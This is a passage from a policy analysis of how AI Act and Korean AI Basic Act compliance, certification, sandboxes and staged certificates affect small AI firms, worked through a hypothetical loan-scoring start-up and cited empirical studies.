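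The Commission staff document also builds on the 2021 figures, and adds that costs would rise by 34% without the harmonised standards. The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary promise to prepare for the Act. A fifth of them expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20–50%. The others gave no figure. Counting these groups at 80%, 65% and 35%, and everybody else at zero, gives 34%, so the Commission seems to have treated "don't know" as "no increase". The average among companies that gave a figure would be about 57%. Nearly half of the companies surveyed had more than 750 employees, so the result is weak evidence about small ones.

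Late standards also give companies less time to prepare. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) reports that companies needed at least 12 months to apply the standards but would have had only about six. The EU has since postponed the duties.

### Korean start-ups before the law took effect

The most quoted Korean figure is that only 2% of AI start-ups had a plan for dealing with the AI Basic Act. It comes from a survey by Startup Alliance, a start-up support organisation, in December 2025, the month before the Act took effect. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* reports that 48.5% of those surveyed did not know the details and were unprepared, and another 48.5% knew about the law but weren't responding adequately.

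Lee's figure, mentioned earlier, that 98% of 101 start-ups were unready almost certainly comes from the same survey. In a sample of 101, 2% is two companies and 48.5% is 49. Even if the sample was random, the true share of start-ups with a plan could be as high as 7%.

The survey is good evidence that start-ups were unprepared, but it can't show that the law kept any of them out of the market. Many may not offer high-impact AI at all, and so have little to prepare. The survey also doesn't compare start-ups with large companies, which may have been unprepared as well. The government published its guidelines only the day before the law took effect, so a start-up that waited for them before making a plan was not necessarily careless.

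The newspaper's interviews show the difficulty more clearly. One start-up's policy officer had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to go through and could do hardly anything else. Reading them at 15 pages an hour would take 28 hours and cost the invented firm about €2,200, which it could afford. Working out what they mean for a particular product costs more, and most start-ups have no in-house lawyer. The ministry's support desk is free, but some start-ups hesitate to share internal documents and details of their technology.

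Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance sees start-ups increasingly treating their technology as high-impact from the beginning, as a precaution. This is welcome if the product can harm people, but otherwise the start-up bears the cost of compliance without making anyone safer.

### Apps and medical devices

Evidence from other fields doesn't cover AI certificates, but it shows what companies did after rules changed, which is more reliable than what they say they expect to do.

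#### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

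The size of the drop is striking because compliance didn't look very expensive. In one 2019 survey that Renda and colleagues cite, 51% of small businesses had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 on the GDPR. They inferred from costs like these that AI rules would not make investments substantially unprofitable. But such a survey reaches only the businesses that stayed, so it misses developers who gave up or never started.

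The GDPR requires no certificate, so the study can't isolate the effect of certification. It shows that new legal duties can sharply reduce entry in a market with many tiny suppliers who earn little per product. A loan score that brings in €1 million a year is worth a few hours of legal work, but an app built in a weekend may not be. The researchers count apps, not companies. Because the law applied to so many apps at once, they had to rely heavily on comparing the market before and after it took effect. They don't weigh the value of the extra privacy against the lost apps.

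#### First-of-a-kind medical devices

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to market in the United States waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the next company with a similar device. Stern estimates that this delay adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first, which fits the idea that they find the cost of the delay harder to afford.

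A delay of 7.2 months would cost the invented firm €1.08 million if it had no income. Stern also found that the delay had little to do with how new the technology was. Approval became considerably faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. This suggests that part of the delay came from regulators not having decided what to ask for, and AI assessors without finished standards are in a similar position.

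The comparison is limited because high-risk devices need approval from the Food and Drug Administration and usually clinical trials, while a loan-scoring firm in the EU signs its own declaration. The companies that went first were also not a random sample. The 7.2-month figure is therefore a reason to expect early applicants for AI certificates to wait longer, but it can't be used to predict how long.

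#### The shortage of notified bodies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, set stricter conditions for notified bodies and required new certificates for many devices already on sale. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures the European Commission gave in January 2023 when it proposed a longer transition. Only 36 notified bodies had been designated under the new rules. The EU then extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

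The extension kept existing devices on the market, but companies still needed a certificate to sell new ones. A shortage of assessors can therefore protect established products even if the rules treat every applicant equally. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market could have a similar effect.

These figures do not separate small companies from large ones, so they can't prove that notified bodies prefer regular customers with many products, though that is plausible. For AI, the experience matters most to makers of medical software and to face-recognition companies without a standard to follow. Renda and colleagues warned in 2021 that notified bodies with the right skills were in extremely short supply and that a lack of competition among them would raise prices.

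### How a certificate can help an unknown firm

A certificate can also get a small firm into a market. Suppose a bank would earn €100,000 more with the firm's score than with its present one, but would lose €1.5 million if the score turned out to be unsafe. In the earlier example, 10% of the services that applied for a certificate were unsafe, compared with 2.4% of those that got one. The bank's expected loss is therefore €150,000 without a certificate, which is more than it would gain, and €36,000 with one, so the firm gets the customer only if it passes the €40,000 assessment. A well-known supplier might have made the sale without a certificate, because the bank can ask the supplier's other customers.

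Some evidence suggests that certification helps firms grow by giving buyers information about them. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed US factories over 11 years. Factories grew faster after they were certified, and improvements in how they operated did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers, which fits this explanation. However, the factories chose whether to get certified, and some may have done so because they were about to expand.

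Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, avoids this problem with an experiment, though it studied workers rather than firms. She hired 952 randomly chosen applicants on an online marketplace and published either a brief or a detailed evaluation of each one's work. Being hired improved the workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation improved it further. It seems that cautious customers will pass over good newcomers until somebody publishes credible information about them. Unlike these workers, who were evaluated for free, a start-up has to pay for its certificate before it knows whether customers will care about it.

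The AI companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) were broadly positive about the AI Act, which they expected to create a level playing field and strengthen public trust. They gave these opinions before the Act's main duties applied, but their views help balance the trade association's statement.

A certificate could also reduce repetition. If it replaced half of each bank's questionnaire, the firm with ten banks would save about €16,000 a year. The saving depends on the banks accepting the certificate, and a bank that answers to its own regulator may ask all the questions anyway. The advantage over competitors would also shrink as more of them got certified, and disappear once they all had. A newcomer would then have to pay for a certificate just to be considered.

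### Lock-in and compliance on paper

Even a certified newcomer has to persuade customers to leave their present supplier. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of what happens when leaving is expensive. It has one supplier and one customer, such as a laboratory and a bank, and works in three steps:

1. The supplier chooses how open to inspection its system is, *t*, and how much effort to put into preventing harm, *e*.
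2. The customer adopts the system only if *t* reaches a minimum level, for example the level needed for a certificate. It then decides how closely to monitor the system, *m*.
3. Harm occurs with probability *θ* − *e*, where *θ* is the initial risk. The regulator can normally punish the supplier only if there is evidence, which appears with probability 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*). More openness and more monitoring both make evidence more likely.

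Switching costs, *s*, matter because evidence is useful to a customer only if the customer can threaten to leave or demand compensation. The model divides the value of this threat by 1 + *s*. A customer that can't leave has less reason to monitor, so there is less evidence and the supplier puts less effort into preventing harm.

The supplier also never exceeds the minimum level of openness, because doing so would cost money and make punishment more likely. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the supplier meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Independent audits (Δ in the model) add a risk of punishment that doesn't depend on the customer or on what the supplier chooses to reveal.

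In their example, the initial risk is 0.6. The last column below follows from their condition that a contract must be worth more to the supplier than its costs and expected penalties.

| Situation | Switching cost *s* | Independent audit Δ | Effort *e* | Remaining risk of harm | Smallest contract worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer locked in | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Easier to switch | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
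| Easier to switch, with audits | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |

Making it easier to switch reduces the risk by about 27%, and adding strong audits removes it. But the smallest contract worth taking then rises by almost two thirds, from 0.12 to 0.20. A supplier with a contract worth 0.15 would leave the market only when strong audits are added. If small suppliers tend to have less valuable contracts, more of them would leave, though some would be suppliers that had stayed in business by neglecting safety.

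Burnat and Davidson use illustrative numbers that they did not fit to data. The model covers a single period, assumes that everybody knows the initial risk, and treats the switching cost and the audits as given. Despite the paper's title, the supplier's size is not a variable. The model also has only one supplier, so it can't show whether a newcomer would win customers from an established company.

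It does describe the invented firm's position quite well. The firm is a customer of the laboratory and has adapted its instructions and scoring formula to the laboratory's model. If changing models would cost another €40,000 in tests, the firm may put up with faults it would otherwise complain about. Its banks are in the same position with their current suppliers. If a bank has to spend €200,000 on new software connections and staff training before it can use the firm's score, a certificate that makes the score worth €64,000 more to the bank in the first year won't persuade it to switch soon.

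## Which designs lower the burden without weakening the check?

An authority can make a check cheaper by lowering the cost of proof or by lowering the standard. In the earlier example, the loan-scoring firm needed 299 failure-free tests at €10 each to rule out a failure rate of 1%. If a public laboratory ran these tests for free, the firm would save €2,990 and the check would still reject the same bad services. If the authority instead allowed a failure rate of up to 3%, 99 tests would be enough. The firm would save only €2,000, and applicants could face three times as many failures.

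It is often hard to tell whether a proposal only lowers the burden or also weakens the check. A shorter form, for example, saves work but may leave out the table that would have revealed a fault.

### Narrower scope and quick rulings

Exempting a firm from the rules lowers its burden the most, but it exposes the people its system affects to every risk that the check would have caught. An exemption therefore makes sense only if the system can't do serious harm or another law already covers that harm.

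*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amendment to the AI Act, contains exemptions of both kinds. AI in a product no longer counts as a safety component if it only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also removes machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, but it requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

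*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study by the Bertelsmann foundation, had proposed going much further. It draws on 15 interviews and a workshop, and the German AI Association supported it. The study would move AI in regulated products generally into the laws for those products. Any sector whose law hadn't been updated by 2 August 2028 would fall back under the AI Act. AI used in the workplace would get its own directive. Credit scoring and insurance would come off the high-risk list, because financial law already requires banks and insurers to validate their models and manage the risks, often in more detail than the AI Act does.

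Lawmakers left credit scoring on the list. This was probably right for now, because much of the relevant financial law protects banks from losses rather than applicants from wrongful refusals. The study proposes updating financial law wherever the AI Act goes further, for instance on human oversight. That could work if the update came before credit scoring was taken off the list. The study's fallback date for product sectors would be a useful safeguard here too.

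Firms unsure whether their service counts as high-impact need a quick answer more than an exemption. Korea's ministry offers quick answers, but it can extend its deadline. The authority could publish its rulings without company names, so that the next firm with a similar product wouldn't have to ask. It also has to decide what happens when it misses a deadline. If the service is then treated as not covered, a backlog removes protection from the people affected. One compromise would let the firm start selling while it waits, as long as it keeps a risk file and logs. If the ruling went against it, the firm would not be fined but would have to meet any later duties. The Korean support desk's figures show that firms want such answers, but they don't show whether the answers get products to market sooner.

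### What the EU amendment gives smaller firms

EU law counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and at most €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. The amendment extends several privileges to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown those limits but have fewer than 750 employees and at most €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets.

| Relief | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps | What it lowers |
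|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for the technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Cost of proof, if the form asks for the same evidence |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Yes | Yes | Cost of proof |
| Simplified versions of some quality management elements | Yes, unless they have partner or linked companies | No | Cost of proof, depending on the Commission's guidelines |
| Fine limited to the lower of the two maximums | Already in the Act | New, except for banned practices | The penalty |

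The hypothetical firm, which has 12 employees, gains from this because until now only microenterprises, with fewer than ten employees, could simplify their quality management. It would lose this option if, say, a bank bought 30% of its shares and so became a partner company. Venture capital funds generally don't count as partners.

The amendment requires the same degree of rigour from every provider, whatever its size, and notified bodies must accept the simplified form. As written, the relief therefore reduces only the work of proving compliance. Its effect in practice depends on the form and guidelines, for which the amendment sets no deadline. A form that omitted error rates by group would lower the standard. If the Commission publishes late, firms preparing for December 2027 will have to start with the long form.

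The relief for mid-caps makes the increase in burden less abrupt for growing companies. In *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), ACT, a trade association for app developers, expects many members to outgrow the small-firm limits "long before they have the compliance infrastructure of a large platform". The lower fines are harder to defend as simplification, because they save nothing for a company that complies. For a mid-cap with €120 million in turnover, the maximum for breaching the high-risk duties falls from €15 million to €3.6 million. The old maximum, an eighth of turnover, may have been excessive.

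The AI Act also requires notified bodies to charge small firms lower fees. A notified body that loses money on small clients may serve them last. A public subsidy avoids that problem by covering the difference.

The amendment could reduce the burden and improve the check by letting deployers, such as the firm's banks, use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when other data wouldn't be enough. Providers of high-risk AI could already do this. Deployers must delete the data afterwards and may not give anybody else access, so an outside assessor might have to send the bank a test program and receive only the error rates.

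#### Does simplification remove protection?

Civil society groups distrust efforts to simplify the rules. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* quotes Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, as saying that simplification is often "more of a cover for dismantling regulation". Another organisation expects the planned questionnaire for fundamental rights assessments to require so little that it will be useless. The study argues that simplification should mean clarification, not deregulation.

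The critics were partly right about the adopted text. A provider that considers its system exempt despite its use in a high-risk area must still register it, but no longer has to publish a short summary of its reasons. It must still write those reasons down, so it saves almost no work, but journalists and affected people can no longer read them. Authorities can still request the full assessment. The amendment also weakens the duty to train staff. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, only to take measures to support that knowledge. This does less damage for high-risk systems, because a separate rule still requires trained people to oversee them.

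Other changes don't fit the critics' description. Letting a bank refer to its existing data protection assessment saves copying and loses no information. The amendment also adds fines for suppliers that withhold information from the companies building on their products. The objection is therefore a good reason to examine each change separately, but not a reason to reject them all.

### Test facilities and subsidies

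A small firm that can pay for an assessment may still lack test data, especially on small groups of applicants. A public facility could pool repayment records from many banks, run each firm's service on them and return only the error rates.

The US standards agency NIST has long done this for face recognition. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies have never seen. In 2019, NIST published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms produced far more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others. This is good evidence that a public facility can find such differences, although a false match is much easier to establish than a wrongful refusal.

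The EU also pays for testing facilities. The first four cover manufacturing, health care, food and farming, and cities, so they would be of little use to a loan-scoring firm. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) says it isn't clear how these facilities fit with the EU's other support for AI firms, and recommends an audit of what is on offer.

If a facility for credit scores cost €2 million a year and tested 100 services, taxpayers would pay €20,000 per service. The main danger is that firms would submit version after version until one passed, so the facility would have to limit attempts and renew its records. Any gap in those records would affect every service tested, and the applicants would bear that risk.

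Subsidised certification is simpler. If the state paid half of a €60,000 assessment for 100 firms, it would spend €3 million and the standard would stay the same. The subsidy should not depend on passing, because that would give firms even more reason to look for a lenient certifier. Subsidies also don't reduce delays, and if assessors are scarce, they will take part of the money by raising their fees. Korea's support for smaller companies is too new to show whether it brings more of them into the market.

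### Foreign certificates and suppliers' evidence

An authority can accept a foreign certificate outright, or it can accept a foreign assessor but require it to apply the authority's own requirements. The AI Act takes the second approach. An assessor outside the EU may act as a notified body if it meets equivalent conditions and its country has an agreement with the EU. A Korean maker of face recognition could then use an assessor who speaks its language and would still have to meet the EU's standard.

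Some evidence about a loan-scoring service is valid in any country. If the service ignored planted instructions in Seoul, it will probably ignore them in Vienna, at least in the languages the assessor tried. But its accuracy for Korean borrowers is weak evidence of its accuracy for Austrian ones. If €25,000 of a €60,000 assessment can be reused, assessment in a second country costs €35,000. Accepting the whole certificate would save that €35,000 too, but Austrian applicants would bear the risk of inaccurate scores, and firms would have a reason to get certified wherever it is easiest. Neither approach has a track record for AI yet.

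Model suppliers could save their customers similar repetition. If 100 firms build on one laboratory's model and each spends €5,000 finding out the model's known weaknesses and the dates of its training data, they spend €500,000 in total. The laboratory could compile this information in one file for far less. The Bertelsmann study proposes a voluntary reference repository for general-purpose models.

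Under the amendment, a supplier that breaches its duty to agree on the necessary information and access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. This gives a firm with 12 employees some of the bargaining power it lacked. Open-source tools are exempt from the duty, but general-purpose models are not. A mistake in the laboratory's file would affect all 100 services, so the file should name the model version it covers, and an assessor should still test the finished score.

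### Grace periods

A grace period gives firms time to prepare, but the people affected go without the protection until it ends. Korea at least excludes serious cases from its grace period.

The EU's exemption for systems already on the market has no end date for private customers, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One lawful sale before 2 December 2027 is enough to exempt later copies of the same design, so a newcomer in 2028 must meet a standard that an older competitor can avoid. A fixed end date for everyone would remove this advantage and still give companies time to prepare.

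Companies in the Bertelsmann interviews generally wanted later deadlines. Bering expected authorities to be lenient at first anyway, and warned that under a formal moratorium authorities couldn't pursue even deliberate and very serious violations. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, another civil society group, suggested two years of milder enforcement for small and medium-sized companies only. His proposal seems better than a general delay if it includes an exception for serious harm, because authorities could still act against the worst cases.

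### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops or tests its product under a regulator's supervision. Under the EU AI Act, the firm and the authority first agree on a plan, which may include tests with real users. The authority then advises the firm on risks and legal requirements, and can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. At the end, the firm receives a report on what it did and learned. Access is normally free for small firms.

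The sandbox doesn't lower the standard. Other laws continue to apply, and Ahern thinks the relevant parts of the AI Act do too. A firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but anybody it harms can still sue. Ahern suggests requiring participants to carry insurance, which would help those harmed if the firm couldn't pay.

#### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

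Ahern's first concern is capacity, because a sandbox needs people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and supervising each project takes a lot of their time. Spain, the first country to open a sandbox under the Act, selected 12 of 44 applicants, including one with a tool for credit ratings and credit risk. If all 27 member states admitted 12 firms per round, 324 could take part, and the rest would need other help. Ahern cites the World Bank's finding that advice centres can reach far more small firms.

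The second problem is coordination between national authorities, which may interpret the same requirement differently. Firms may then choose the sandbox with a reputation for being the most lenient, and governments that want to attract AI companies have a reason to tolerate this. The Commission can reduce the problem by setting common rules, and the amendment extends that power to cover how sandboxes are governed.

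Sandboxes may also fail to attract firms. A firm has to show its trade secrets and weaknesses to officials who may later enforce the law against it. In return, it gets a report that authorities and notified bodies must take "positively into account", but no presumption of conformity. The loan-scoring firm would gain even less than a face-recognition company, because it assesses itself and so has no notified body's review for the report to shorten. One employee working half-time on the sandbox for six months would cost the firm €37,500.

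Some researchers want the exit report to carry a presumption of conformity, so that firms don't have to prove the same things twice. Others fear that taking part in a sandbox would make weak products look safe. A presumption limited to the requirements the authority tested would largely address both concerns. Article 42 of the Act already limits the presumption this way for cybersecurity certificates.

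#### Where the EU sandboxes stand

In June 2025, only Spain had a sandbox in operation, and Ahern found no detailed public plans in 16 of the 27 member states. The amendment moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, four months before the duties for loan scoring begin. If a sandbox opened on the deadline, a firm that entered that day and stayed for six months would finish two months after the duties began.

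The amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to small firms and mid-caps. ACT expects it to help members in financial technology, if it proves accessible. But the sandbox is only for systems the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. The loan-scoring firm builds on someone else's model, so it couldn't enter. Few small firms train their own general-purpose models, so the priority would help fewer of them than it appears to.

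Firms can also test under real conditions outside a sandbox. The Act already allowed this for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, and the amendment adds AI in regulated products. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act limits such tests to six months, which can be extended once by another six months. Participants must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

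#### What the UK financial sandbox achieved

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened the first sandbox for financial firms. Firms try their products on a limited number of customers for about six months, with help from a case officer, and can then apply for permanent authorisation. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants into the sandbox in the first five rounds.

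Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, compared firms that had entered a sandbox with firms that would enter in a later round. Entrants raised 15% more capital over the next two years, and their probability of raising capital rose by 50%. About 75% of sandbox firms were still operating at the time of the study, compared with 60% of similar firms outside it. The effect on funding was larger for small and young firms and for investors who didn't know the firm, and smaller if the chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that the sandbox reduced uncertainty about both the firm and the rules.

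Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, are more sceptical. They also found that participants did better than similar outsiders, but they did not find that participants did better after the sandbox than before, so the FCA may simply have picked good firms. Their fundraising comparison covers only 38 participants and 38 other firms, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. They found that more start-ups entered an industry and raised money after one of its firms had been in the sandbox, perhaps because others could copy what the regulator had accepted. But firms may have applied from industries that were about to grow anyway.

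Firms did not enter at random in either study, so the 15% is plausible but not proven. Both studies also measure business success rather than customer safety, and a firm can raise more money without having a safer product. The FCA requires safeguards for customers but doesn't insure them against losses.

### A staged certificate

The assessor could shorten the wait for a certificate by adapting the FCA's limit on customers. It could certify a service early for a small number of decisions and raise the cap as evidence accumulates.

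After 299 failure-free tests, the certificate allows 1,000 monitored decisions. Even at a failure rate of 1%, the expected number of failures is ten, although there is about a 5% chance of more than 15. If none of the 1,000 decisions fails, the assessor has 1,299 failure-free cases and, with the same 95% confidence, a tighter bound on the failure rate. Each new cap keeps the expected number of failures at ten or fewer:

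| Failure-free cases so far | Failure rate ruled out | Decisions allowed in the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,299 | 0.23% | 4,300 |
| 5,599 | 0.054% | 18,700 |
| 24,299 | 0.012% | 81,100 |

A single failure shouldn't end the process, because even a good service with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one failure in its first 1,000 decisions. After one failure, the next cap would be about 2,700 instead of 4,300. After seven, it would drop just below 1,000. If the rules allow failures, the assessor should require a somewhat higher confidence level at each stage, because repeated checks give a bad service more chances to pass.

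The bound also depends on noticing failures. Because these failures turn approvals into refusals, a loan officer could look for them by reviewing every refusal. If the officer catches only 80% of the failures, 1,000 decisions count as about 800 tests, and the next cap should be 3,700.

#### Who carries the risk?

A serious objection to the staged certificate is that real applicants would serve as test cases. At a failure rate of 1% and €1,000 of harm per failure, 1,000 decisions would cause €10,000 of expected harm, which is also what another 1,000 tests would cost the firm. Without safeguards, the staged certificate would only shift that cost from the firm to the applicants.

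Having an officer review each refusal lowers the total to €5,000. If the service refuses 300 of the 1,000 applicants and each review costs €10, the firm or the bank pays €3,000. An officer who catches 80% of the failures reduces the expected harm to €2,000. Applicants still bear that harm, and nobody can compensate a person whose case went unnoticed. The assessor should therefore recheck a sample of the reviewed refusals, and the firm should set money aside for any failures this uncovers. Applicants should know about the arrangement and be able to choose a human decision without a longer wait.

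They may also benefit. If the bank's current method makes this kind of mistake in 2% of cases, even a service at the 1% limit would make half as many.

An overall cap can still leave a small group at high risk. If recent immigrants make up 5% of applicants, about 15 of the 299 tests will involve them, which is only enough to rule out failure rates above 18% for that group. Of the roughly 50 recent immigrants among the first 1,000 applicants, nine could suffer a failure. The certificate needs a separate cap for each such group, or officers must decide those cases themselves until the assessor has run more tests.

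Like any method that replaces early tests with monitoring, this one works only for mistakes that somebody can detect and reverse quickly. Before the first stage, the assessor must still examine whether the score causes people who would have repaid to be turned away.

For loan scoring, the staged certificate lowers the cost of entry without a special standard for small firms. A newcomer with one bank and 500 applications a month would take two months to reach the initial cap of 1,000 decisions, so the cap would hardly restrict it. A company that wanted to score 10 million applications a year would reach the cap within an hour and would have to do far more testing before a full launch.
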